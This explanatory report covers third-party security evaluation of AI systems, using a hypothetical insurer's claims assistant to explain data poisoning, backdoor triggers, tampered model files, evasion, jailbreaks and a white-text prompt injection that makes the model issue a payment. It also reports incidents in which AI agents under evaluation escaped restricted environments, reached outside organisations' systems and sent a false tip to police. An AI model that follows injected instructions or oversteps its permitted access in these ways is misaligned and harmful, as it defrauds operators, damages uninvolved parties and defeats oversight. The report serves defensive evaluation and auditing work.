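# How third-party evaluators assess the adversarial robustness and supply-chain integrity of AI systems

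## What an outside security evaluator is asked to judge

In a third-party security evaluation of an AI system, a person or organisation that neither built nor runs the system assesses how well it withstands deliberate attack. The evaluator judges its adversarial robustness, which is how far it keeps its specified behaviour when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs. The evaluator also judges the integrity of the model supply chain, which means that nobody has altered a component without authority since a stated point. The supply chain includes everything that goes into a deployed model or that the model passes through: training data, base model, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), conversion, files, loading code and hosting.

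Neither question covers ordinary inaccuracy. If a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, mislabels a photograph nobody has tampered with, that is a quality problem with no attacker involved. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. This report, AI 100-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts the known attacks on machine learning and defines terms for them. It is voluntary guidance, intended as a starting point rather than a complete list.

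### Developer, deployer and evaluator

The developer is the organisation that trains or modifies a model. The deployer puts an AI system into use, often with a model that someone else made. The third-party evaluator is independent of both. One company can be both developer and deployer, as when a bank trains its own fraud classifier. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the work is more often split among several organisations for generative AI, which produces text or images. For example, one organisation collects the data, another trains the model, and a third builds the application.

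A hypothetical motor insurer receives 5,000 claims a month and processes them with an AI assistant. Claimants upload photographs of the car and documents such as a repair estimate. An image classifier grades the damage in the photographs as minor, moderate, severe or total loss. A language model reads the documents and compares the amount claimed with the policy and the damage grade. It then either passes the claim to a human handler or calls a tool that can pay up to €2,000 without human approval. Larger claims go to a handler, who can also type questions about the file to the model.

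The insurer trained neither model. A contractor built the classifier by fine-tuning a public base model on 80,000 photographs from old claims. The language model is open-weight, meaning its developer lets anyone download the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. To save memory, the insurer used a copy that an unrelated volunteer had quantized by converting the weights from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. Since anyone who trains or modifies a model counts as a developer, this system has at least four developers: the maker of the base image model, the contractor, the maker of the language model and the volunteer.

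An outside evaluator whom a regulator asks whether anybody tampered with a language model's training data has almost no evidence to use. Few developers of foundation models (large general models that others adapt) publish key details of their data sources, Vassilev and colleagues note, and in most cases no single body controls all the data. A dataset can be a list of web links, so an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can change what the next developer downloads. The original developer's test results are of limited help because they describe the full-precision weights. The same report cites research in which attackers exploited widely used quantization methods so that a model that appeared benign at full precision became harmful once quantized.

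The developer of the language model cannot answer for the claims assistant either. It never saw the payment tool or the upload page, and both create openings that the bare model lacks. Nor is there a settled division of duties to fall back on. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clearer responsibilities across developers, deployers and users among the work still to do. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use for AI, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.)

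An outside evaluator is independent and may have specialist skills. It can examine only what the deployer and developers agree to give it access to, so it may not see more than the insurer does.

### Why each question needs its own answer

Suppose the evaluator attacks the classifier with 1,000 doctored photographs and it grades 990 of them correctly, well above the threshold the insurer set beforehand. Suppose also that, before the contractor delivered the classifier, someone altered it so that it grades any photograph with a small green sticker on the bumper as a total loss. None of the 1,000 photographs shows a green sticker, so the test result is accurate but doesn't reveal that the model is compromised.

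In the reverse case, the evaluator confirms that every file of the language model matches, bit for bit, what the named supplier released, and that reliable records account for each step since training. A claimant then uploads a repair estimate containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to treat the claim as approved and release €1,950. The model calls the payment tool. Nobody has altered a component, but the model the insurer approved follows instructions it finds in documents.

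A reader told only that a system "passed security testing" therefore cannot know which of the two questions the evaluator examined.

### The attacks and where they enter

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The stage is probably the most useful of these to an evaluator, because it determines where to look for evidence. An evaluator can try out an attack on a running system, but has to look for traces of an attack on training, because it would already have happened.

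**Data poisoning** happens earliest, when an attacker places material in the training data to change the model's behaviour. At the insurer, a dishonest handler might have labelled a few hundred old photographs of lightly scratched cars as severe damage, knowing that the contractor would train on them.

A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger, such as the green sticker, is present. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data, changing the weights directly, or changing the training code. Usually the attacker must manipulate both the training data and the later input, and Vassilev and colleagues say that no other attack in the literature requires both. Backdoors therefore concern both of the evaluator's questions, because they enter through the supply chain and are triggered by an input. The same report cites studies in which backdoors in a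 pre-trained model survived later fine-tuning and additional safety training, so the contractor's work on the base image model would not reliably have removed one.

A **tampered file** is a model file that someone has altered after its maker finished with it, whether in a public repository, in transit or in the deployer's own storage. The attacker may change the weights or insert malicious code. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe model formats in which loading a file can run code hidden inside it. In that case the insurer's server is compromised, though the model itself may work normally.

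A **substituted model** is a model running in place of the one the deployer approved. An attacker may have swapped it in, or a hosting company may have switched to a cheaper version without telling anyone. Checking signatures on files, a practice called model signing, does not by itself show which model a remote server is running, because every file involved can be genuine.

The remaining attacks target a system in use. In **evasion**, the attacker alters an input so that a classifier gets it wrong, often with changes a person would not notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known one, a photograph of a school bus that a classifier labels an ostrich after researchers added faint noise. A claimant would want a smaller error, such as one caused by a pattern that makes the classifier rate a minor scratch as severe.

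A **jailbreak** is user input that gets a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. For example, a claims handler colluding with a claimant might get the language model to draft a false repair invoice, even though the developer trained it to refuse to help with fraud.

**Prompt injection** means placing instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model acts against its user's or operator's intent. The white text in the repair estimate is an example. Vassilev and colleagues call this the indirect form, because the attacker works through a document or web page that the system reads. They also recognise a direct form, in which the system's main user types instructions that override those of the application's designer. Jailbreaks and injections use many of the same wording tricks, but the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and often the victim in an indirect injection.

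| Attack | Point in the life cycle | What the attacker controls | Class in AI 100-2, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | Data poisoning (NISTAML.013) |
| Backdoor | Planted in training or by altering the model, triggered in use | Training data, weights or code, then an input | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) |
| Tampered file | Between training and loading | The stored or transmitted file | No class of its own; nearest is model poisoning (NISTAML.051) |
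| Substituted model | At deployment or later | Hosting, or the choice of files | No class of its own |
| Evasion | Use | An input to a classifier | Evasion (NISTAML.022, and .025 for attackers who can only query the model) |
| Jailbreak | Use | The user's own prompt | Direct prompting, indexed as prompt injection (NISTAML.018) |
| Prompt injection through a document | Use | Material that the model reads | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) |

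The two rows have no class of their own because Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. They leave attacks on the platforms around a model to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. That scope is reasonable for a taxonomy, but an evaluator who used the index as a checklist could complete every entry without checking whether the approved model is the one running.

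The word "integrity" has two meanings in this field. In AI 100-2 (Vassilev and colleagues), an "integrity violation" is any attack that forces a system to misperform against its intended objectives, including evasion and prompt injection. The white-text attack is therefore an integrity violation even though the model's supply-chain integrity is intact. A report that uses the word in both senses will mislead some readers. It is also safer to cite an attack by name as well as by number, because the document's status page has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on page x, where the index begins.

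NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agentic systems, in which a model takes actions through tools, and adds a separate index of attacks on them. The claims assistant is a small example of such a system because it can act through a payment tool. Until NIST finalizes the draft, the March 2025 edition is the one to cite.

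### How the work differs from a penetration test

AI systems disrupt every part of the penetration test, which is familiar to many companies that buy security assessments. In this test, hired testers attack a network or application as an intruder would. They record the steps that reproduce each flaw they find, and after the owner fixes it, they confirm that those steps no longer work.

An attack on a language model can be hard to reproduce because the model usually picks its words partly at random. The same repair estimate may trigger a payment on one run and a referral to a handler on the next. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the NIST workshop raised the same problem with incidents, which are hard to reproduce afterwards when outputs vary under similar conditions. One success shows that an attack is possible, but one failure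 shows very little, so an evaluator has to report a success rate over many attempts. An image classifier will normally give the same file the same grade, but an attacker can keep varying the photograph.

Flaws are also harder to diagnose in a model than in conventional software. A tester with a conventional program's source code can often point to the faulty line, but model weights have no such line. They are several billion 4-bit numbers, which can't be searched for a phrase such as "green sticker". Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit weights for vulnerabilities as they often can with open-source software. The evaluator has to reason from the model's behaviour and its provenance, the record of where a component came from, who produced it and what they did to it.

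An evaluator is also asked to judge the repair. Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands that an attacker typed into a form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. But a language model receives instructions and data in a single channel, and current defences do not protect it against every technique. A developer can train a model to resist a particular white-text message and still leave it vulnerable to a paraphrase.

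This pessimism has some theoretical support. In June NIST (2026) announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, lead author of the taxonomy, that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems to AI. According to the announcement, carried by EIN Presswire as *NIST Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*, no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. This means that a successful prompt always exists, but the proof gives no method for finding it, and a search could be quick or impractically difficult. The proof gives an evaluator good reason to refuse any request for a certificate of complete robustness, but it doesn't measure how weak a given system is. Testing is still useful because closing off the easy attacks can make a successful one take more resources than many attackers will spend.

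When no patch exists for the model, the remedy is often to change the system around it. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the damage from bad outputs. If 25 of the insurer's claims in a month contained a successful injection, the €2,000 limit would cap the loss at €50,000. A €500 limit would cap it at €12,500 without any change to the model, but the handlers would have more work.

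Ordinary penetration tests are still useful. Smith and Ingram criticize conventional assessments for overlooking the risks particular to AI, but they are nearly as critical of academic attack research, much of which ignores operating conditions and may fail in practice. An intruder who already has access to the machines often has an easier way to corrupt a model's output than adding calculated noise to its input. An evaluator who spent the whole budget testing doctored photographs would miss a likelier attack if the contractor's file server still had its factory password.

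## Agreeing the claim, the access and the test conditions

The motor insurer might begin by asking an outside evaluator whether its claims assistant is robust. No test can answer that, because the question doesn't specify what the assistant must withstand or how often it may fail. Before testing starts, the insurer and the evaluator need to agree on a security claim, which states that an identified system will behave acceptably against a stated attacker, with a stated threshold. They also need to agree on how far into the system the evaluator may look and how to prevent the test from harming people who aren't involved in it.

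### Writing a claim that a test could refute

A claim starts by specifying an exact version of the system, because a product such as "the claims assistant" keeps changing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the most advanced AI companies, lists settings that can change a system's behaviour while the model inside it stays the same. These include the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model), input and output filters, the tools the model can call and the limits on how often a user may try. The paper uses the term configuration drift when such changes leave an audit result outdated or incomplete. If the insurer rewrites its system prompt the week after the test, the evaluator's figures describe a system that the insurer no longer runs.

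Deciding where to draw the system boundary is harder. A narrow boundary makes the test cheaper, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the whole. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may enable harm once software chains many of its tool calls. An audit may also cover a company's best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. Testing only the insurer's language model would be a mistake, because the loss occurs when the model calls the payment tool. If the insurer's staff had a second copy of the assistant with a higher payment limit, a claim about the public copy would not apply to theirs.

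The protected outcome is the event that must not happen, described so that two people watching the same test would agree on whether it did. For example, testers will find it much easier to agree on whether "the tool paid a claim that the file, without the attacker's instructions, does not support" than on whether "the model obeyed malicious instructions".

The claim also needs to specify an attacker, including limits on what that person knows, can access and can spend. A deployer is obviously tempted to assume a weak one. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published a technical report on third-party assessments. The report lists common reasoning flaws that reviewers find in safety arguments, including overconfidence about an adversary's limits when simple techniques might be enough. The insurer's language model is open-weight, so even a claimant at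 home who guesses which model it is can download it and test thousands of doctored repair estimates on it without the insurer seeing any. The claim should specify an attacker who has already done this.

Finally, the two sides choose a metric and a threshold. The metric is usually an attack success rate, and they need to agree its unit in advance, because a supplier who can choose the unit afterwards will choose the one that gives the lower rate. Suppose each doctored document has an independent 1% chance of triggering a payment. The success rate is then 1% per attempt, but if an attacker may submit ten versions, the rate per attacked claim is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

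A claim for the assistant could read as follows. The release number, date and limits are invented, as is everything else about the insurer.

> Release 4.2 of the claims assistant, as configured on 1 October 2026, consists of the upload page, the image classifier, the 4-bit language model, the system prompt and the payment tool with its €2,000 limit. The attacker is a claimant who can download the public language model, has no inside knowledge of the system prompt or the classifier, and may submit up to ten versions of the documents for each claim. Against this attacker, the assistant pays a claim that the file does not support in no more than 2% of attacked claims.

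The 2% comes from the loss the insurer is willing to bear. If 1% of its 5,000 monthly claims used this attack, that would be 50 claims, and a 2% success rate would mean one wrongful payment a month, costing at most €2,000. A 10% success rate would mean five, costing up to €10,000. The 1% is a guess and probably won't stay constant, because fraudsters who hear that the attack works will use it more.

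This claim covers only attacks through documents. The insurer would need separate claims for doctored photographs, a colluding handler and the integrity of the model files.

Specialists often write more loosely than this. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for a short audit, in which evaluators with three weeks and access through an application programming interface (API) found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The conclusion states the time and the access, which is more than many security reports do. But it puts no number on "reliably", so it is hard to know what result would have contradicted it.

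The agreement should also name the changes after which the claim is no longer valid. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings come with explicit conditions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. For the insurer, those changes would include a new model file, a new tool, an edited system prompt or a higher payment limit.

Who designs the tests also affects what the result will mean. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between outsiders who check the developer's own evaluations, those who apply their own methods, and those who mainly lend expertise or staff. If the contractor that built the image classifier has already tested it, the evaluator could repeat those tests. The Forum notes that this may require a near-identical version of the model, which is often difficult to obtain. Repeating the tests can expose errors in how the contractor ran them, but it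 would not show whether the contractor chose the right attacks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria, which seems clearly right for a claim about a determined attacker.

### What each kind of access can reveal

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence and security institute RUSI (Royal United Services Institute), defines three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send queries and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the logits, which are the scores a model computes for each possible next piece of text. White-box access gives the evaluator the weights, architecture, training data and development documents.

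In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues used the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how a developer trained and deployed a system, such as its methods, code, data, documentation and internal test results. They observed that audits of leading AI systems had relied mainly on black-box access. They argued that white-box access allows stronger attacks and closer study of how a model works, and that outside-the-box access lets auditors scrutinise the development process and target their tests better.

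With black-box access to the claims assistant, an evaluator submits claims as a claimant would and sees which ones the assistant pays. This can reveal evasion, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and it tests the whole system, including the payment tool. Many failed attacks prove much less than one successful attack, because a better attacker might have found wording that the evaluator missed. Black-box testing will almost certainly miss a backdoor, because the evaluator would have to include its trigger, the green bumper sticker, by chance. It also cannot rule out hidden code that runs when a model file is loaded, or establish which file produced the answers.

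Grey-box access helps most with attacks that nearly succeed. Suppose the assistant refers a doctored claim to a handler. An evaluator who sees only that output can't tell whether the model gave the payment call a probability of 40% or one in a million. An evaluator who also sees the logits can, and so knows which attacks to develop further. The logits don't show where the model came from or what anyone did to it.

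An evaluator with white-box access can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the model's output, and use the results to search for a successful attack instead of guessing. The evaluator can also compare files with the supplier's published ones, look for statistical traces of tampering, and fine-tune a copy to find behaviour that the safety training suppresses. Finding nothing does not rule out a backdoor, however. White-box work on a copied model also cannot reveal faults in the upload page or the payment tool, because the copy does not include them.

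Outside-the-box access reveals faults in process. The contractor's records might show that one handler labelled all the suspicious photographs, or that the insurer downloaded its quantized model from a volunteer without checking a signature. But records cannot show how the system behaves under attack. The Frontier Model Forum points out that documentation describes a system's intended design, not how it was implemented in operation.

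An evaluator with only black-box access, through the upload page, would have weaker tools than the attacker in the claim above, because the claimant can inspect the internals of the public language model at home. Giving fuller access is easier for the insurer than for a company that keeps its models closed, because the insurer can hand over the language model without anyone's permission. But it has no records of how the developer trained the model, so it can't provide those.

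An attack that an evaluator computed from the weights may fail against the whole system because a filter or a payment rule blocks it. A deployer could fairly object to a report full of attacks that no claimant could carry out. The sensible course is to develop attacks with the deeper access and then test them on the whole system with only the access a claimant has. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors need a version of the system without its safeguards to estimate how bad things could get if the safeguards fail.

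Labels such as "grey-box" are too loose to put in a contract. Hurel and colleagues count access to the logits as grey-box, while Brundage and colleagues include logits in an audit level that they describe as black-box. The agreement should instead list each item the evaluator can access.

### Secrecy, theft and the arrangements to prevent them

Developers have serious reasons to refuse deep access. Hurel and colleagues name seven security risks of outside evaluation: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, compromised credentials, and access that persists. Any of these could lead to the model being misused as a weapon. They think these risks remain poorly mapped, so developers restrict access out of caution and evaluators lack the information to do the job properly.

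The Frontier Model Forum worries more narrowly that outsiders may be unable to reproduce a developer's test exactly if doing so would reveal sensitive techniques or require infrastructure the company cannot securely share. It also notes that a detailed description of a safeguard could help somebody defeat it. These are the developers' own views, and secrecy is convenient for a company with something to hide. But the concerns aren't pretexts, because a stolen copy of the weights works without any of the filters the developer placed around the model.

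Hurel and colleagues propose matching the controls to the type of access. They distinguish six types, ranging from simple queries to access to the computers on which the model runs, and give an indicative severity for each combination of access type and risk. For each risk, they then list technical, procedural and contractual controls and assign them to the developer, the evaluator or both. The principles, familiar from ordinary computer security, are to give people the least access the task needs, set an end date, share as little data as possible, and plan as though an intruder were already inside. The framework rests on the judgement of 39 experts, gathered through three workshops and consultations. Google supported the project.

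Brundage and colleagues give examples of such controls. An auditor might work at the company's offices or on a monitored laptop that the company issues. A company can split its secrets among several auditors so that none of them sees everything. It can also use a "clean team", a practice from mergers in which a group may read confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues also want the testing environment to keep the company from observing or influencing what the auditor does, because a company that can watch the tests can train its system to pass them.

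Software may eventually protect both sides at once. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tested its PySyft framework with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The tests used secure enclaves, areas of a processor that shield their contents from the rest of the machine. According to Brundage and colleagues, these trials have involved only small systems not in production. NIST lists a research and development agreement with OpenMined among its news, so the US government evidently sees some promise in the approach.

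Hurel and colleagues considered only closed frontier models. The insurer's language model is free to download, so the insurer instead has to protect its claimants' documents, its fraud rules and the contractor's classifier. It could give the evaluator made-up claim files, let the evaluator examine the classifier only on the insurer's own machines, and cancel every test account on the last day of the evaluation.

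### How much the evaluator takes on trust

Evaluators have to take some things on trust, however deep their access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that make these assumptions explicit, so that readers know how far to rely on an audit. They give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
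|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions and some internal information | Most of what the company states | Achievable now | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, staff interviews | That the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
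| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a wholly new means of evasion and that well-studied cryptography holds | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

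The largest practical step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on formal statements by company staff. At AAL-2, the auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence, re-runs a sample of the company's own tests, and checks that the model being examined is the one in use. Audits at either level can expose mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch deliberate fraud.

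Brundage and colleagues say in their summary that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically and organisationally feasible. Later in the paper they soften this slightly for AAL-3, calling it at least very difficult, but still call AAL-4 infeasible. So for now, no outside audit can rule out that a determined company has deceived its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to meet AAL-1 and the few leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon.

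Independence matters more as the auditor takes less on trust, so the proposed safeguards tighten with each level. AAL-1 requires only standard disclosures of conflicts of interest. At AAL-2 the auditor must disclose the terms of the engagement, avoid depending on a few clients for revenue, and observe a cooling-off period when staff move between audit work and industry. At AAL-3 someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. AAL-4 adds several teams with no shared dependencies, probably with government involvement. At every level, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A company should be able to correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions.

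The scheme is a proposal, and several of its many authors work at organisations such as METR and Apollo Research that already do evaluations and would presumably gain from more of them. That is a reason to treat the recommended levels with some care, though it doesn't make the scheme wrong. I would put more weight on the column listing what is taken on trust than on the dates or the prices.

Brundage and colleagues wrote the levels for developers of general-purpose models no more than a year behind the state of the art. Much of the scheme is of no use at the insurer, which has no secret training runs to uncover and no large stock of chips to account for. Even the cheapest level would cost more than the insurer would lose in two years at €10,000 a month, the higher of the two losses worked out for the claim above. The label "AAL-2" would therefore not fit a report about the claims assistant.

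The practice of recording what nobody checked does carry over. For example, the insurer's evaluator might record that it assumed, without checking, that the contractor delivered all its training photographs and that the test copy matches the live system. The independence rules also carry over easily. The insurer can require the evaluator to disclose any past work for the contractor. It can also fix the fee before testing begins, so that the fee doesn't depend on the result, and give up any right to rewrite the findings.

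### Containing the test

A successful attack on the live claims assistant would pay out real money, so evaluators usually test a copy in which a dummy tool records each payment request and pays nothing. But the copy differs from the system named in the claim being evaluated, and Brundage and colleagues warn against treating a staging configuration as a stand-in for production without establishing that the two match. The evaluator can reduce this doubt by comparing the configurations line by line and then repeating a few attacks on the live system, with the insurer's staff posing as claimants and ready to reverse any payment.

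Containment matters even more when the evaluator attacks with an AI agent or tests a system that can act widely on its own. In 2026, several agents under evaluation reached real systems. According to The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that models trying to complete a benchmark during a test of their hacking abilities had left a restricted environment, reached the open internet and compromised infrastructure at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

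The Space Lab reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations. That is about one case in 47,000 runs, so a small pilot would almost certainly have missed the problem. A security company's co-founder explains in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Agreeing network access in writing and then checking it could have prevented this.

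The same writer counts roughly 30 accounts, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or evaluation. He thinks the true number of incidents is probably over 80, and that about half reached an outside party. His company sells security products and the larger figure is his own tally, so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

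US agencies responded with guidance, led by NIST's centre for AI testing. The centre has changed its name twice, which can confuse people looking for its publications. In June 2025 NIST (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, following the order that requires agencies to write "super intelligence" for AI. Older evaluations still carry the name CAISI, and Gold (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that there were more than 40 of them by May. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists backdoors in foreign systems among the things the centre assesses. Like the developer's own tests, an evaluation of the insurer's language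 model by the centre would not cover the volunteer's 4-bit copy.

On 16 October 2026 CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices. Their title, as NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* page gives it, is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The National Law Review summarises all ten, in five stages:

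- **Prepare (practices 1 and 2).** Operators put technical controls in place and ready their staff. They give agents only the access that a task needs, use machines once and discard them, and permit connections only to listed addresses through a monitored gateway. They should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.
- **Detect (3 and 4).** Operators watch for unexpected activity and secure the monitors themselves. They keep agents away from the logs and plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent strays outside its boundary.
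- **Respond (5 and 6).** They preserve evidence, including tool calls that the system rejected, and shut down the affected runs.
- **Recover (7).** They rebuild from verified copies and confirm, for instance by replaying the incident, that the new controls would have caught it.
- **Report (8, 9 and 10).** They inform the affected parties, notify government and share information with the public where appropriate.

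The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend having independent outsiders assess an organisation's controls, monitoring and detection. They also advise using AI systems as attackers only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems.

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though deployers may use the practices too. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise its operator's limits. Actions resulting from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed, so the white-text payment at the insurer would fall outside the definition. The agencies seem to have left such attacks to separate guidance that is not yet finished, rather than overlooked them, as the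 TechRadar writer suggests in calling this a blind spot. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to extend NIST's general incident guidance to attacks on AI systems. Until that extension exists, an evaluator can use the containment measures from the October practices but should not treat their definition as a list of what to test for.

His objection about victims is harder to answer. The organisations that the agents reached were not training or evaluating anything. He reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. ExecutiveGov reported that participants in NIST's May workshop had already asked for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' duties. Before the first test, the insurer and its evaluator can write terms that set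 which addresses the test machines may contact, who can stop the run, who keeps the logs, and a deadline, say 24 hours, for telling any outside party the test has reached.

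## The evidence a deployer should supply

After the insurer and the evaluator agree on the claim, the evaluator asks for evidence. Attacking the claims assistant shows how it behaves during the test, but not who labelled the contractor's training photographs, how the volunteer produced the 4-bit model, or whether anyone has raised the payment limit since the insurer approved the system. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) separates testing from auditing along these lines. Testing produces observations of behaviour under particular conditions, while auditing means judging whether the evidence as a whole, including test results, logs and documents, is adequate for a defined claim.

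The evaluator should request the evidence before testing starts, because some records are soon deleted and others affect how the tests are designed. If an insurer deletes its upload logs after 60 days, for example, another day of logs is lost for each day the evaluator waits. An evaluator who knows a filter's rules can design an adaptive attack, meaning one aimed at that particular defence, instead of trying tricks that the filter already catches.

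### What to ask for

An evaluator can list the insurer's claims about the system and ask for the artefact that would support each one. This works better than requesting "all security documentation", which may bring in hundreds of pages without the one log that matters. Owotogbe and colleagues likewise advise auditors to start from the claim rather than from whichever test is available. They want providers and deployers to keep records of system versions, data provenance, configurations, evaluation settings, monitoring, incidents, external dependencies and decisions about robustness.

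Several checks in the request use a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash, so two parties can compare hashes instead of whole files. For the fictional claims assistant, the request could look like this:

| What the insurer claims | Artefact needed | Who can produce it | Independent check | What its absence means |
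|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release 4.2 is the system in use | Export of versions and live configuration, including the system prompt | Insurer's IT team | Read the settings from the live server and compare them line by line | The test results describe no identifiable system |
| The component list is complete | Bills of materials for the software and the AI components | Insurer, with lists from its suppliers | Scan the server for files and libraries that the list omits | Nobody can tell which newly reported flaws matter |
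| The models came from the named suppliers | Download records, source addresses, hashes and signatures | Insurer for the downloads, suppliers for the published hashes | Recompute the hashes and compare them with the suppliers' own | The files could be anyone's, so the evaluator can't vouch for their origin |
| The contractor trained on 80,000 genuine, correctly labelled photographs | Fine-tuning records: dataset version, label history, code, settings, hash of the base model | Contractor | Regrade a random sample and trace odd labels to the person who entered them | Poisoning remains an open question |
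| Earlier tests found few successful attacks | Raw attack logs with every prompt or image, output and setting | Whoever ran the tests | Rerun and rescore a sample | The earlier result is only a statement |
| The filters stop injected instructions | Defence settings: filter versions, rules, thresholds, and which inputs they cover | Insurer and the filter's supplier | Send a known bad document by every route into the system | A good test result may reflect a badly aimed attack |
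| The model can't pay more than €2,000 | Tool permissions on the payment server | Insurer's payments team | Request larger payments on a test copy | Assume the model can do whatever its login allows |
| Staff would notice an attack | Monitoring records: alerts, thresholds and reviewers' notes | Insurer's operations team | Stage an attack and time the response | A lack of alerts carries no weight |
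| There have been no serious incidents | Incident register, complaints and reversed payments | Insurer and suppliers | Compare the register with the complaints and reversals | Perhaps nobody looked |
| Suppliers will report faults and changes | Supplier contracts and past notices | Insurer's purchasing team | Ask to see a notice that a supplier actually sent | The insurer may learn of a change only from its effects |
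| Nothing important has changed since approval | Dated change history with the name of each approver | Insurer and contractor | Compare it with file dates and old configuration snapshots | The results hold only for the day of the test |

Suppliers can replace raw attack logs with a summary more easily than any other item, but a summary can be wrong even if nobody lied. In a fictional example, an earlier tester reports four wrongful payments in 160 attempts, or 2.5%. The raw log contains 200 attempts, because the tester discarded 40 runs that ended in an error. In ten of those 40, the assistant had requested the payment before the error occurred, so the rate is 14 in 200, or 7%. Calculating how far such a rate could be off also requires the raw counts.

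A usable log includes failed and crashed runs as well as successful ones. For each run, it records the exact input, the output, every tool call (including those the system rejected), the model version, the system prompt and the temperature (which controls how random the model's word choice is). It also records how many tries the tester allowed and the rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. An investigator who has the settings can at least repeat the conditions, even if the model answers differently.

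The insurer's own operating logs need similar detail. Owotogbe and colleagues want an auditor to check that the logs capture inputs, outputs, model versions, settings, alerts and failures. The insurer should also keep the logs for a defined period and protect them from unauthorised changes. Claims contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details, so the insurer may have good reason to withhold some of the logs. It could let the evaluator read a sample on its premises, or hand over a sample with names replaced by codes, as long as the evaluator chooses the sample.

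Some items are more informative when read together. An empty incident register is reassuring if the insurer reviews alerts every day and detected the evaluator's staged attack within an hour. If the insurer has no monitoring records, the empty register shows only that it recorded no incidents.

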